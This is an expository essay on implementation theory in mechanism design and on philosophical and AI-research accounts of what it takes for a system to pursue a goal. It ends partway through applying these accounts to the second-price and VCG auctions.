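# Implementation theory and whether a mechanism pursues the social choice function it implements

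## What does it mean for a mechanism to implement a social choice function?

Implementation theory is the part of economics that studies which collective goals people can reach through rules when everyone acting under the rules pursues their own interests and knows things the rules' author does not. It belongs to mechanism design, a wider field that covers auctions, voting procedures, contracts and the provision of public goods such as roads. Leonid Hurwicz founded mechanism design, and he shared the 2007 Nobel memorial prize in economics for it with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson.

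Economists in the field write freely of goals. Maskin's prize lecture, *Mechanism Design* (2007), starts from a "desired outcome or social goal" and looks for an institution that would "attain that goal". An auction that reliably gives a painting to whoever values it most attains a social goal, but it is much less clear that the auction itself has that goal. Philosophers and computer scientists usually require more before they say that a system pursues a goal, for instance that it would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Perhaps an auction is only a fixed way of turning bids into a winner and a price, and the goal belongs to whoever wrote the rules.

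The theory grew out of a debate over central planning. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planned economy could match or even beat the free market, while Friedrich von Hayek and Ludwig von Mises denied it. Maskin (2015), in *Friedrich von Hayek and mechanism design*, names this dispute as Hurwicz's direct inspiration. Hurwicz was frustrated that both sides had left terms such as "decentralization" undefined, and his papers of 1960 and 1972 supplied definitions broad enough to cover a market, a planning bureau and almost any other way of reaching a collective decision.

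### States, outcomes and messages

A *state* consists of the private facts on which the right outcome depends, usually the participants' preferences. Economists call each participant's share of these facts their *type*. An *outcome* is whatever the group has to settle, such as the winner of an election, or who gets a painting and what each bidder pays. A *social choice function* f assigns to each possible state θ the outcome f(θ) that ought to occur in that state. When several outcomes would be equally acceptable, theorists use a *social choice rule*, which may assign more than one outcome to a state. In *Implementation Theory*, Maskin and Sjostrom (2002) suggest thinking of such a rule as embodying a planner's judgements about welfare. The rule has the form of a list of conditionals, each giving the acceptable outcomes if a particular state holds.

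A *mechanism* consists of a set of permitted messages for each participant and an *outcome function* g, which maps every combination of messages to an outcome. Messages can be bids or ballots, and Corchón's survey *The Theory of Implementation* (2007) also allows raised flags and gestures. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) compares Hurwicz's mechanism to "a machine that compiles and processes the received messages".

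Implementation is difficult because f takes states as inputs, while g takes messages. A government that knew which roads its citizens most wanted could pass a law ordering them, as Maskin remarks, and an auctioneer who knew the bidders' values could hand the painting to whoever valued it most. Usually neither has this information. The participants do, but they will tell the truth only if it suits them.

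What joins states to messages is *equilibrium*, a combination of strategies from which no participant gains by departing alone. In each state the participants' preferences make some combinations of messages equilibria and others not. The mechanism *implements* f if, for every state θ, at least one equilibrium exists and every equilibrium leads to the outcome f(θ):

{ g(m) : m is an equilibrium in state θ } = { f(θ) }, for every θ.

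This condition compares only outcomes. Maskin and Sjostrom call their notion of implementation consequentialist because the structure of the mechanism does not matter so long as its equilibrium outcomes are the right ones. They also describe the planner as relying on the participants' equilibrium actions "to indirectly cause the socially optimal outcome to come about". In that description, the planner has the purpose and uses the mechanism to achieve it through the participants' actions.

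### Alice, Bob and the energy authority

Maskin's lecture illustrates each part of the definition with a small example. An energy authority must choose gas, oil, nuclear power or coal as the energy source for a society of two consumers, Alice and Bob. Alice cares mostly about convenience and Bob about safety. Their rankings of the options also depend on which of two possible states holds, because both put little weight on the future in state 1 and a great deal in state 2.

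| | Alice, state 1 | Bob, state 1 | Alice, state 2 | Bob, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | gas | nuclear | nuclear | oil |
| Second | oil | oil | gas | gas |
| Third | coal | coal | coal | coal |
| Last | nuclear | gas | oil | nuclear |

The authority wants a source that both consumers rank first or second. Only oil qualifies in state 1 and only gas in state 2, so f(state 1) = oil and f(state 2) = gas. Alice and Bob know which state they are in, but the authority does not.

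The authority could ask Alice and Bob which state they are in. Suppose it chooses oil if both announce state 1, gas if both announce state 2, and tosses a coin between the two if they disagree. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always announces state 2, which raises the chance of gas from 0 to one half if Bob announces state 1, and from one half to 1 if he announces state 2. Bob prefers oil to gas in both states, so he always announces state 1. The authority therefore tosses a coin every time and makes the right choice half the time.

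Now let Alice choose Top or Bottom while Bob, at the same moment, chooses Left or Right, with these results:

| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: Top** | oil | coal |
| **Alice: Bottom** | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, if Alice plays Top, Bob gets oil from Left and coal from Right, and he prefers oil. If she plays Bottom, he gets nuclear power from Left and gas from Right, and he prefers nuclear power. Left is better for him either way. Alice can work this out. Against Left, she gets oil from Top and nuclear power from Bottom, so she plays Top and the outcome is oil.

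In state 2, Alice plays Bottom whatever Bob does, because she prefers nuclear power to oil if he plays Left and gas to coal if he plays Right. Bob then faces nuclear power, his last choice, or gas, his second, so he plays Right and the outcome is gas. The equilibrium in each state is the only one, so the table implements f.

The table is closer to the failed scheme than it looks. If we call Top and Left "state 1" and Bottom and Right "state 2", Alice and Bob are again announcing the state, and they get oil if both announce state 1 and gas if both announce state 2. The only difference is what happens when they disagree. Instead of a coin toss, they get coal if Alice announces state 1 and Bob state 2, and nuclear power in the opposite case. The authority wants neither coal nor nuclear power in either state, and neither is ever chosen in equilibrium, but these two outcomes give Alice and Bob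 a reason to announce the state honestly.

The authority's aim appears in this example only as its reason for choosing this table over another. Nothing in the table's four cells refers to anyone's first or second choice, and an authority that wanted oil in state 1 and gas in state 2 for a different reason, such as a pipeline contract, could use the same table. Alice and Bob do not hold the aim either. Each wants the source he or she likes best, and neither gets it in either state. In state 1, Alice prefers gas to oil but accepts oil because Bob's choice leaves her nothing better.

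### Who the designer is

Economists call whoever chooses the mechanism the *designer*. In Maskin's examples, a government that provides public goods usually also decides how to determine their amounts and financing, and the seller of an asset often chooses the auction format. For national elections, the designers are the framers of the constitution, who may have prescribed the voting procedure long in advance. For a new house, they are the buyer and the builder, who negotiate the contract that will bind them.

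These people have very different relations to the rules. A seller is present when the mechanism runs and wants the money. The framers of an old constitution are dead, though an electoral procedure may still serve one of their goals. The buyer and the builder participate in their own mechanism. None of this affects the definition of implementation. Corchón notes that, in the theory, the "we" who want an outcome could be a democratic society, a dictator or a benevolent planner.

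The designer's goal need not be public-spirited either. Maskin lists two standards for judging an auction: whether the assets go to the bidders who value them most, and whether the seller raises as much money as possible. A seller who can choose between the two will presumably care about the second. In the Academy's popular account, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007), the committee expects the choice of an institution to "reflect the interests of the designer". The phrase "social choice function" can therefore mislead, because the mathematics doesn't require f to be good for society or for anyone in particular.

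### What the participants know

Whether a mechanism implements f depends on how one expects people to play, and theorists use several notions of equilibrium. In a *Nash equilibrium*, each participant's message is a best reply to the messages the others actually send. This notion fits Alice and Bob because they know the state, but they must also predict each other's play correctly. Alice plays Top in state 1, for example, but would do better with Bottom if Bob played Right.

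A *dominant strategy* is best whatever the others do, as Left is for Bob in state 1. If every participant has one in every state, nobody needs to predict what anyone else will do. But Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, with at least three possible outcomes and no restriction on preferences, the only social choice functions that make honesty a dominant strategy for everyone are dictatorial, meaning that the same person always gets his or her favourite.

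*Bayesian equilibrium* is appropriate when participants know their own types but can only assign probabilities to the others'. A strategy then specifies a message for each type a participant might have, and each message must be best for that type on average over the others' possible types.

The Academy illustrates the Bayesian case with a piano. Erika owns it and Peter may buy it, and each has a private valuation between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. They name prices simultaneously and, if Peter's is higher, trade at the midpoint. In the equilibrium that the committee works out, Erika asks 2x/3 + 1/4 when the piano is worth x to her, and Peter bids 2y/3 + 1/12 when it is worth y to him, except near the ends of the range. They therefore trade only if Peter's valuation exceeds Erika's by at least 1/4. If x is 0.3 and y is 0.5, she asks 0.45, he bids about 0.42, and they don't trade,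 though any price between 0.3 and 0.5 would have left both better off.

A designer might well want the function "sell whenever y is greater than x". Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism implements it in this setting if Erika and Peter are free not to take part.

### The revelation principle, and equilibria nobody wanted

The *revelation principle* makes it possible to prove this for every mechanism, even though a mechanism's messages can be anything. In a *direct mechanism*, each participant reports a type, truthfully or not. The principle is that if a mechanism produces certain outcomes in equilibrium, some direct mechanism produces the same outcomes in an equilibrium where everyone reports truthfully.

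The proof starts from an equilibrium of any mechanism, in which a participant of type t sends the message m(t). We can then build a direct mechanism in which reporting type t′ leads to the outcome that m(t′) would have led to. If a participant of type t could gain by reporting t′, she could also have gained in the original mechanism by sending m(t′) instead of m(t), so her original message would not have been part of an equilibrium. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium of the direct mechanism, and it leads to the same outcomes. Corchón explains this through a mediator, to whom you describe yourself and who then plays the original game as well as possible on your behalf. Lying would only make the mediator play worse for you. So to show that no mechanism works, it is enough to show that no direct mechanism does.

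The outcome function of such a direct mechanism is f itself, applied to the agents' reports rather than to the facts f was meant for. Anyone can read f off the outcome function, so the rules reflect the designer's aim more closely than Alice and Bob's table did, but they still do not show why the designer chose f.

The revelation principle guarantees a truthful equilibrium but does not rule out other equilibria. Corchón gives the example of a firm that asks its workers whether they are fit, then gives hard work to the fit and light work to the unfit. Suppose the firm ignores a single report that disagrees with all the rest. If everyone tells the truth, no worker can change anything by lying alone, so honesty is an equilibrium. But if all the workers are fit and all claim to be unfit, no worker can change anything by telling the truth alone, so lying is also an equilibrium. The workers seem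 unlikely to settle on the honest equilibrium, since lying gets them all light work.

Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, had already made this distinction. They called a mechanism a *truthful* implementation if honest reporting is an equilibrium and leads to an acceptable outcome, which economists now call *partial* implementation. *Full* implementation requires the equilibrium outcomes to be exactly the acceptable outcomes in every state. For a social choice function, which assigns a single outcome to each state, this is the condition displayed earlier. Alice and Bob's table meets it, but the firm's questionnaire does not.

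Under full implementation, a designer can claim that any equilibrium the participants reach will deliver f, while under partial implementation the designer can claim only that f will result if they reach the right equilibrium, which the rules do not guarantee. This problem is common in practice. The Academy reports that double auctions like the one for the piano have infinitely many equilibria, some of which yield no gains from trade.

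### Which goals rules can serve

A social choice function can be fully implemented in Nash equilibrium only if it is *monotonic*, a condition Maskin identified in the 1970s. Monotonicity means that if the function selects outcome a in state θ, and nobody's ranking of a falls relative to any other outcome when the state changes to θ′, then the function also selects a in θ′.

The energy authority's function passes. Oil is right in state 1 and wrong in state 2, but in moving to state 2 oil drops below coal and nuclear power in Alice's ranking. Gas is right in state 2 and wrong in state 1, and in moving to state 1 it drops below coal and nuclear power in Bob's. Maskin then changes the example so that it fails:

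| | Alice, state 1 | Bob, state 1 | Alice, state 2 | Bob, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | gas | nuclear | gas | nuclear |
| Second | oil | oil | oil | oil |
| Third | coal | coal | nuclear | coal |
| Last | nuclear | gas | coal | gas |
| **The authority wants** | **oil** | **oil** | **nuclear** | **nuclear** |

Bob's ranking is now the same in both states, and Alice's differs only in the order of her two worst options. No mechanism implements this function. If one did, it would have an equilibrium in state 1 that leads to oil. The same pair of strategies would also be an equilibrium in state 2. Bob would have no reason to change his strategy, because his preferences are the same. Alice would change hers only to get gas, the only option she prefers to oil. But she also prefers gas to oil in state 1, so if she could get it by changing her strategy, the pair would not be an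 equilibrium there. The mechanism would therefore have an equilibrium in state 2 that leads to oil, although the authority wants nuclear power in that state.

Rules that work through people's choices cannot achieve a goal that depends on a difference nobody acts on. The authority may have excellent reasons to care how Alice ranks coal against nuclear power, but Alice never has a reason to act on that ranking.

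Conversely, Maskin showed that any monotonic rule is implementable if there are at least three participants and the rule satisfies *no veto power*, meaning that the rule must accept any outcome that everyone, except possibly one person, ranks top. The proof shows how to construct a mechanism for such a rule. In Maskin and Sjostrom's version, each participant announces an outcome, a state and a whole number.

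- If all announce the same outcome and the same state, and that outcome is acceptable in that state, they get it.
- If exactly one participant dissents from such an agreement, she gets the outcome she proposes only if, going by the state the others announced, she would like it no better than theirs. Otherwise the others' outcome stands.
- In every other case the numbers determine whose proposal prevails.

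Suppose everyone reports the same false state, and the resulting outcome is unacceptable in the true one. Monotonicity guarantees that someone prefers another outcome that she would not prefer in the false state. She can dissent and get it, so the shared lie is not an equilibrium. This breaks down with two participants, because when their announcements conflict it may be impossible to tell who departed from the agreement. Benoît and Ok (2008), in *Nash implementation without no-veto power*, showed that with three or more people, monotonicity is enough without the no veto power condition if the mechanism can also use lotteries or awards, neither of which occurs in equilibrium.

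Later theorists let participants move in sequence or assumed more about how they reason, which allowed them to implement many functions that are not monotonic and so cannot be implemented in Nash equilibrium. Maskin and Sjostrom point out that some of these mechanisms rely on the threat of a very bad outcome, such as the destruction of valuable goods, to keep participants from deviating. If participants did deviate, they would have every reason to renegotiate rather than let the goods be destroyed, and if they can renegotiate, the threat is empty. The definition of implementation takes g as fixed, so each combination of messages leads to its assigned outcome even when everyone, including a planner who could intervene, would by then prefer another.

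## What must be true of a system for it to pursue a goal?

The energy authority's table gives Alice and Bob oil in one state and gas in the other, as the authority wanted. But reliably producing a result is weak evidence of pursuing it, since rivers reliably reach the sea. Philosophers have tried for most of a century to say what else pursuing a goal requires, and computer scientists have joined them now that they build machines whose behaviour looks purposeful. Some look at a system's behaviour, some look at its internal workings, some ask what it would do if the world worked differently, and some ask whether assuming it has a goal helps us predict it. They mostly agree that people pursue goals and stones don't, but they disagree about thermostats.

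### Persistence and plasticity

From the 1950s on, the philosophers of science Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel wanted an account of goal-directedness that did not mention minds, so that it could cover an animal looking for food, the regulation of body temperature and a self-guiding torpedo. In this tradition, behaviour is *plastic* if it can reach the same end from different starting points and by different routes, and *persistent* if the system compensates for disturbances. A rat shows both if it finds the food from any corner of a maze and climbs over a barrier that an experimenter puts in its way.

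A marble in a bowl also seems to show both, since it rolls to the bottom from any point on the rim and comes back if you push it away. Nagel excluded such cases by requiring that the disturbance and the compensation be independent, meaning that the laws of nature allow either to occur without the other. The marble fails this requirement because the force that returns it depends directly on how far you have pushed it. Sweating in hot weather meets the requirement, because heat and sweating go together only through the body's regulating organs, and a person in whom those organs fail can be hot without sweating.

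A system's goal is harder to identify from its behaviour when the system fails to reach it. A cat may wait for hours beside a hole in which no mouse lives. If its goal is to catch a mouse, there is no mouse for its behaviour to converge on, and an observer who sees only the behaviour could equally say that its goal is to sit by a hole. One can reply that the cat would pounce if a mouse appeared, and would go elsewhere if it learned that the hole was empty. This seems right, but it relies on what the cat takes to be in the hole and on what it would do in other circumstances, and neither is part of the observed behaviour.

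### Goals and representations

The philosopher Philip Pettit starts from how a system represents its environment. He developed his account with Christian List to decide whether companies, churches and states are genuine agents. In *Group agency*, List and Pettit (2011) argue that some groups are agents over and above the people who compose them. On this account, an agent has goals, represents its environment, and acts on its goals in light of those representations. A goal is a condition that, when unfulfilled, prompts the system to act to bring it about.

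Pettit illustrates this with a simple robot. Suppose it keeps the bottles on a counter upright. When one falls, the robot detects where it lies, goes there and raises it, trying again if the bottle slips. Keeping the bottles upright is a goal of the robot because it acts only when one has fallen. The robot also has representations, because its movements depend on which bottle has fallen and where. A machine that swept levers across the counter once a minute would raise a few bottles too, but its movements would not depend on the bottles.

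Now suppose that someone in the next room operates the robot by remote control. The robot may move exactly as before, but the agent is the person at the controls, who has noticed the fallen bottle and wants it upright. Pettit also declines to count a robot as an agent if its programmer has listed every possible arrangement of bottles in advance, with a response to each, so that the robot only finds the present arrangement in the list and carries out the response. With such a *look-up table*, the programmer has already matched every action to its situation.

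This exclusion is harder to defend than the one for remote control. A programmer also wrote the ordinary robot's software, and in principle someone could write out the behaviour of any finite machine as a table. So the difference must be in how the robot gets from the situation to the movement. The ordinary robot has an inner state that represents the bottle's position and uses it to work out a movement that will raise the bottle, while the other robot matches a pattern. Two such robots could behave identically for years, and we would have to open them up to tell them apart.

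Alice and Bob's table is literally a look-up table that gives a source of energy for each pair of choices. Not every outcome function has this form. An auction's rules may instead give a formula for calculating the price from the bids.

In *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* (2014), Pettit also distinguishes two kinds of evidence that something is an agent: how it deals with its impersonal surroundings, as the robot deals with bottles, and how it deals with other agents. For groups, he argues, only their dealings with other agents can settle in practice whether they are agents, and the groups we recognise as agents can all make contracts and commitments, as people can.

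### Acting differently if actions had different effects

We can expose the look-up table without opening the robot by rewiring the levers so that they push down where they used to lift. Because the programmer wrote the list for the old levers, the robot will keep making the old movements and press fallen bottles into the counter. A person in the same position would soon change what they did.

The AI paper *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of agency on this contrast. It proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its *policy*, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world in a different way. It compares a firm that sets its price to maximize profit with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to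 price, but the rock would not change if the pipe were wider. Both do their jobs as well as possible, so performance alone cannot explain why the firm is an agent and the rock is not.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but there is ice on the floor. With probability p = 0.75 it ends up where it was heading, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. A mouse that heads right finds the cheese with probability

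pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,

and one that heads left finds it with probability 0.30. Changing either p or q reverses the advantage:

| | Chance of cheese, heading right | Chance of cheese, heading left |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.75, q = 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| p = 0.75, q = 0.1 (cheese usually on the left) | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| p = 0.25, q = 0.9 (mouse usually slips) | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The last row distinguishes pursuing the cheese from moving towards it. On very slippery ice, a mouse that wants the cheese should head away from it. If the mouse learns to do so, we have good evidence that its heading depends on the heading's effects. A mouse with a fixed habit of turning right would do as well as one that learns in the first row, but worse in the other two.

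However, the cheese must stay in its new place long enough for the mouse to discover the change and form a new habit. If an experimenter moves the cheese for a single trial, the mouse cannot know it has moved, so going the wrong way proves nothing.

Further experiments of the same kind can tell ends from means. Suppose the experimenter changes the setup so that where the mouse ends up no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. A mouse that cared only about cheese would stop adjusting to the ice. If it kept adjusting, it would be seeking a particular square for its own sake.

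Kenton and colleagues then apply their definition to a thermostat. Suppose someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold, making the room colder. Because the thermostat does not adapt, it is not an agent by itself. But if the designers had known about the altered heater, they would have built a different thermostat. The thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, so the two together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI systems trained by reinforcement, in which rewards shape behaviour over many trials. The training process is an agent, but the finished system generally is not, because its policy no longer changes. In their view, simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that made them.

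A rock wedged into a pipe and the plumber who put it there also adapt when taken together, because the plumber would have picked a bigger rock for a wider pipe. But that system includes a person, and it would be a mistake to attribute its agency to the rock alone. The definition does require us to say which system we are asking about.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies the right agents only under certain assumptions, for example that every agent always chooses a best policy and that the experimenter can change how every variable depends on the others. They show that if a person and a robot have the same objective, the procedure wrongly treats them as a single agent.

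### Prediction

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) asks the more practical question of how we predict what things will do. He describes three strategies. From the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics and what a thing is made of, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. From the *design stance*, we ignore the materials and assume that the thing will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the *intentional stance*, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and expect it to do whatever would further its goals if those beliefs were true.

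The intentional stance, which predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires, works for people, most animals and chess computers. A chess position usually allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are any good, so a player who assumes that the opponent wants to win can ignore the rest. Dennett holds that if the stance reliably predicts much of a system's behaviour, that is enough for the system to really have beliefs and desires.

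This looks too generous, since we can find some desire to fit any behaviour. Dennett raises this objection himself, using the lectern in his lecture room as an example. If we suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we will predict that it stays put, and it does. He replies that we learn nothing new by attributing these beliefs and desires to the lectern, because we chose them to fit what we already knew. With people, animals and computers, however, the strategy lets us make predictions that we have no other practical way of making.

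Thermostats fall in between, and Dennett calls them a degenerate case. He points out that a thermostat connected to different inputs and outputs could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say that its inner states are about temperature in particular. He then imagines engineers improving it with an eye that recognises shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also chooses its own fuel, buys from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition makes it harder to use the device for anything except keeping a room warm. Eventually a change in its surroundings would alter its inner state and lead it to act in a way that suits the new conditions, and Dennett thinks we can then say that it contains a representation of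 its environment. So although his criterion concerns only prediction, systems that meet it in a rich way tend to have the representations that Pettit requires.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, would rather not count thermostats as pursuing goals at all. Under his *unity condition*, we may explain behaviour by a goal only if the goal unites episodes that nothing simpler unites. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, so we gain nothing by adding that the creature wants food. Another animal finds food in many ways, prompted by different sights and smells. These episodes have in common only that each time the animal could do something to get food and did so, so we can't describe the pattern without mentioning food.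 Bennett treats this as a matter of degree, but he thinks some things don't qualify even to a small degree, including the thermostat, which has one kind of input and one kind of output.

### What a thing is for and what it tries to do

An alarm clock is for waking people, but it seems odd to say that it tries to wake them. Larry Wright's work on function in the 1970s helps explain why. On his analysis, the function of a thing is Z if the thing is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of its being there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but pumping is their function because it explains why there are hearts and the noise does not. For an artefact, the explanation usually involves someone's choice. An alarm clock has a bell because its maker expected the bell to wake people.

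Wright gave a parallel account of goal-directed behaviour. A system does something for the sake of a goal if doing it tends to bring the goal about and the system does it because of that tendency. Attributing a function to a thing explains why it exists or is where it is, whereas attributing a goal to it explains why it behaves as it does. An alarm clock rings at seven because someone set it for seven, and it rings even if its owner is away on holiday. If the clock had a sensor in the mattress and rang louder until the bed was empty, it would come closer to trying to get the sleeper up, because its behaviour would depend on whether the sleeper had got up.

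Dennett connects the two more closely. He holds that we can identify an animal's beliefs and desires only by using facts about what natural selection designed it to do. Bennett objects that people explained one another's conduct by beliefs and desires for centuries before anyone thought of evolution. He thinks we can have reason to attribute wants to an animal without knowing how it came to have them, because what counts is how it behaves, and would behave, in various environments. If he is right, we can learn from a thing's history what it is for without learning whether it pursues anything. Market rules generally have a function in Wright's sense, since somebody adopted them for the results they would bring.

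### Does the goal lie in the observer?

Dennett's emphasis on prediction may suggest that goals belong to whoever is doing the predicting. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he wrote that whether something is an intentional system depends on how someone tries to explain and predict its behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) draw a stronger conclusion in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that any measurement of it reveals only how well a formal model fits the system.

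Part of their case concerns behaviour. Some researchers score a system by how well we can predict what it does by assuming it optimises a given quantity. But if a mouse is in a maze with no cheese, every path is equally good, so wandering at random is optimal. The same is true if a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, and whether we describe the mouse as seeking the black hole depends on how we set up the model.

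They think the problem of *granularity* goes deeper. When a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, its goal might be to get this piece, to get any piece, to stop being hungry, or to prevent another mouse from eating. Each of these goals is a slightly more or less detailed version of another, and there seems to be no general way to choose between them. Adding a second mouse to the maze also creates a computational problem. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects, and the calculations grow too quickly to be practical.

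Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system does not help much either, because different systems may pursue the same goal by quite different means and so may share no internal feature that marks it. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and then trained another classifier to identify a network's task from its raw weights, the numbers that determine what it does. The classifier did no better than chance. They add that part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse might be looking for cheese while aware only of looking for something yellow.

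These arguments vary in strength. The missing cheese and the black hole are problems for measures that look at a single environment, and Rajcic and Søgaard say that such technical problems are easy enough to fix. An experimenter can put cheese in the maze, or remove the black hole on one side, and see whether the mouse behaves differently. The example of the two mice shows that a calculation is hard, but a hard calculation can still have a right answer. The neural network experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. Its designers concede that their classifier's limitations may partly explain the result, although a more flexible version did no better. It is also doubtful whether a network that sorts points into two groups pursues a goal at all, since it has a task only in the sense that someone trained it for one.

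The problem of granularity is more serious, but experiments can reduce it. For example, we can offer the mouse a different cheese, or feed it first. Bennett describes a similar test for a monkey that gives an alarm call when a leopard is near. The monkey might want the others to climb trees, or it might want them to believe that there is a leopard. If it calls only when climbing is the useful response, the first, simpler description is enough. If it also calls when the others could use the information in some other way, we need the second. Some questions may remain after every such experiment. Dennett accepts that two interpretations of a person may fit about equally well, and that there is then no fact about which is correct. He adds that it is still an objective fact that both fit and that others do not. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether a mouse wants cheese or only something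 like cheese, even though the mouse clearly wants food and a stone does not.

Dennett also answers the charge that goals exist only in the observer's interpretation. We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it would succeed does not depend on our choice. To show this, he imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords from physics alone, without considering the broker's beliefs and desires. They will still miss a real pattern unless they see that the broker could have ordered the same 500 shares by countless other movements, with the same effect on the market.

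Kenton and colleagues concede, however, that what their procedure identifies as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the modeller includes, so part of Rajcic and Søgaard's case survives. If we leave the cheese out of the model of the mouse, the procedure will identify being in the right-hand square as the mouse's goal. If we put the cheese back and leave out the mouse's choice instead, the mouse's position will count as the decision. Experiments can identify decisions and goals once somebody has chosen the variables. Rajcic and Søgaard do not call attempts at measurement misguided, but they ask researchers to state their assumptions openly and suggest placing systems in realistic simulations to see how features such as persistence develop. Whether a system pursues a goal can therefore be an objective question, provided that we first say what the system includes and which goal we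 mean.

### Three tests

These accounts yield three tests, which one can put to a set of market rules as well as to a mouse.

*Correction after failure* tests whether a system acts to bring a condition about when it finds the condition unmet. The test comes from the older work on persistence and from Pettit's definition of a goal. It is the easiest to apply, because one can often just watch the system. Its weakness is that a look-up table can pass it.

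Kenton and colleagues' test of *counterfactual adaptation* is whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects and it could learn of this. The test fits Wright's requirement that the system act as it does because of what the action tends to bring about. To apply it, we have to change the effects of the system's actions or reason carefully about what would happen if we did.

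*Representation of the goal inside the system* is the test of whether some part of the system represents the condition and helps to produce the behaviour. Pettit's account gives the test its main support, since it requires the goals and representations to belong to the system itself and not to someone operating it. Dennett supports it indirectly. He expects sophisticated systems to develop representations, though he doesn't make them part of his criterion. Rajcic and Søgaard deny that such representation is necessary, citing research on mice whose brains appear to track progress through a task without representing the goal explicitly. Failing this test is therefore weaker evidence against pursuit than failing the others.

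Applied to the examples above, the tests often give different answers:

| | Correction after failure | Counterfactual adaptation | Representation of the goal inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock in the pipe | no | no | no |
| Robot with a look-up table | yes | no | no |
| Thermostat | yes | no | arguably, in its setting |
| Thermostat with its designers | yes | yes | yes, in the designers' minds |
| Mouse that learns | yes | yes | uncertain |

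The accounts differ most on the thermostat. It restores the temperature whenever the room cools, as Braithwaite and Nagel would expect of a goal-directed system, and one could argue that its setting and its reading are a crude goal and a crude representation in Pettit's sense. Dennett accepts it as a degenerate case, Bennett rejects it, and Kenton and colleagues count it only together with its designers. Which answer matters depends on why someone is asking. A tenant who wants a warm room needs the thermostat to correct the temperature, which it does, but an engineer about to replace the heater needs to know that the thermostat will not adapt to the new one.

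## Does a VCG auction pursue efficiency?

Nothing in Alice and Bob's table referred to what the energy authority wanted. In auction theory, the rules of the *VCG mechanism* do include the designer's aim, as a formula for total value that the auctioneer must maximize. The mechanism is named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, who published versions of it between 1961 and 1973. The aim is *efficiency*, which here means that no other available outcome is worth more in total to the participants. If any fixed set of rules pursues a goal, the VCG mechanism is a good candidate.

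### The second-price auction

Ruth, Sam and Tom want the same painting, which is worth 10 to Ruth, 7 to Sam and 4 to Tom. Each hands in a sealed bid. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid what the painting is worth to them, Ruth wins, pays 7 and gains 3. The outcome is efficient because she values the painting most.

The economist William Vickrey proposed this format in his 1961 paper *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* and explained why honest bids are best. Ruth's bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays if she does. If she bids less than 10 and still wins, she pays the same 7 as before, and if she loses, she misses a painting she could have bought at a profit. Bidding more than 10 changes the result only when the highest other bid is between 10 and hers, and then she pays more than the painting is worth to her. A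 bid of 10 is therefore a dominant strategy, though bidders in laboratory experiments don't always see this.

In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, where winners pay their own bids, Ruth would gain nothing by winning with a bid of 10. She has to bid less, by an amount that depends on what she expects the others to bid. Vickrey worked out the equilibrium for N bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each bids (N − 1)/N of their value, or two thirds when there are three bidders. Since everyone lowers their bid by the same proportion, the person who values the painting most still wins. But if the bidders expect different things of one another, some will lower their bids more than others, and the painting can go to someone who values it less. Vickrey wanted to avoid this and to spare bidders from guessing at one another's values. He also considered charging the third-highest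 bid, and found that bidders would then bid more than their values.

### The general rule

The same idea works when there are many items, or when the participants have to choose a single outcome for everyone. Each participant reports a value for every possible outcome. Call an outcome x, and write W(x) for the total value that everyone except Ruth reports for it. The auctioneer then follows two instructions:

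- Choose the outcome x* for which Ruth's reported value plus W(x*) is highest.
- Charge Ruth the highest value that W can reach at any outcome, less W(x*).

Ruth's charge is the loss her presence causes the others, calculated from their reports. The auctioneer works out everyone else's charge in the same way. In the sale of the painting, the others could have had a total of 7 without Ruth and get 0 with her, so she pays 7. The others get 10 with or without Sam, so he pays nothing.

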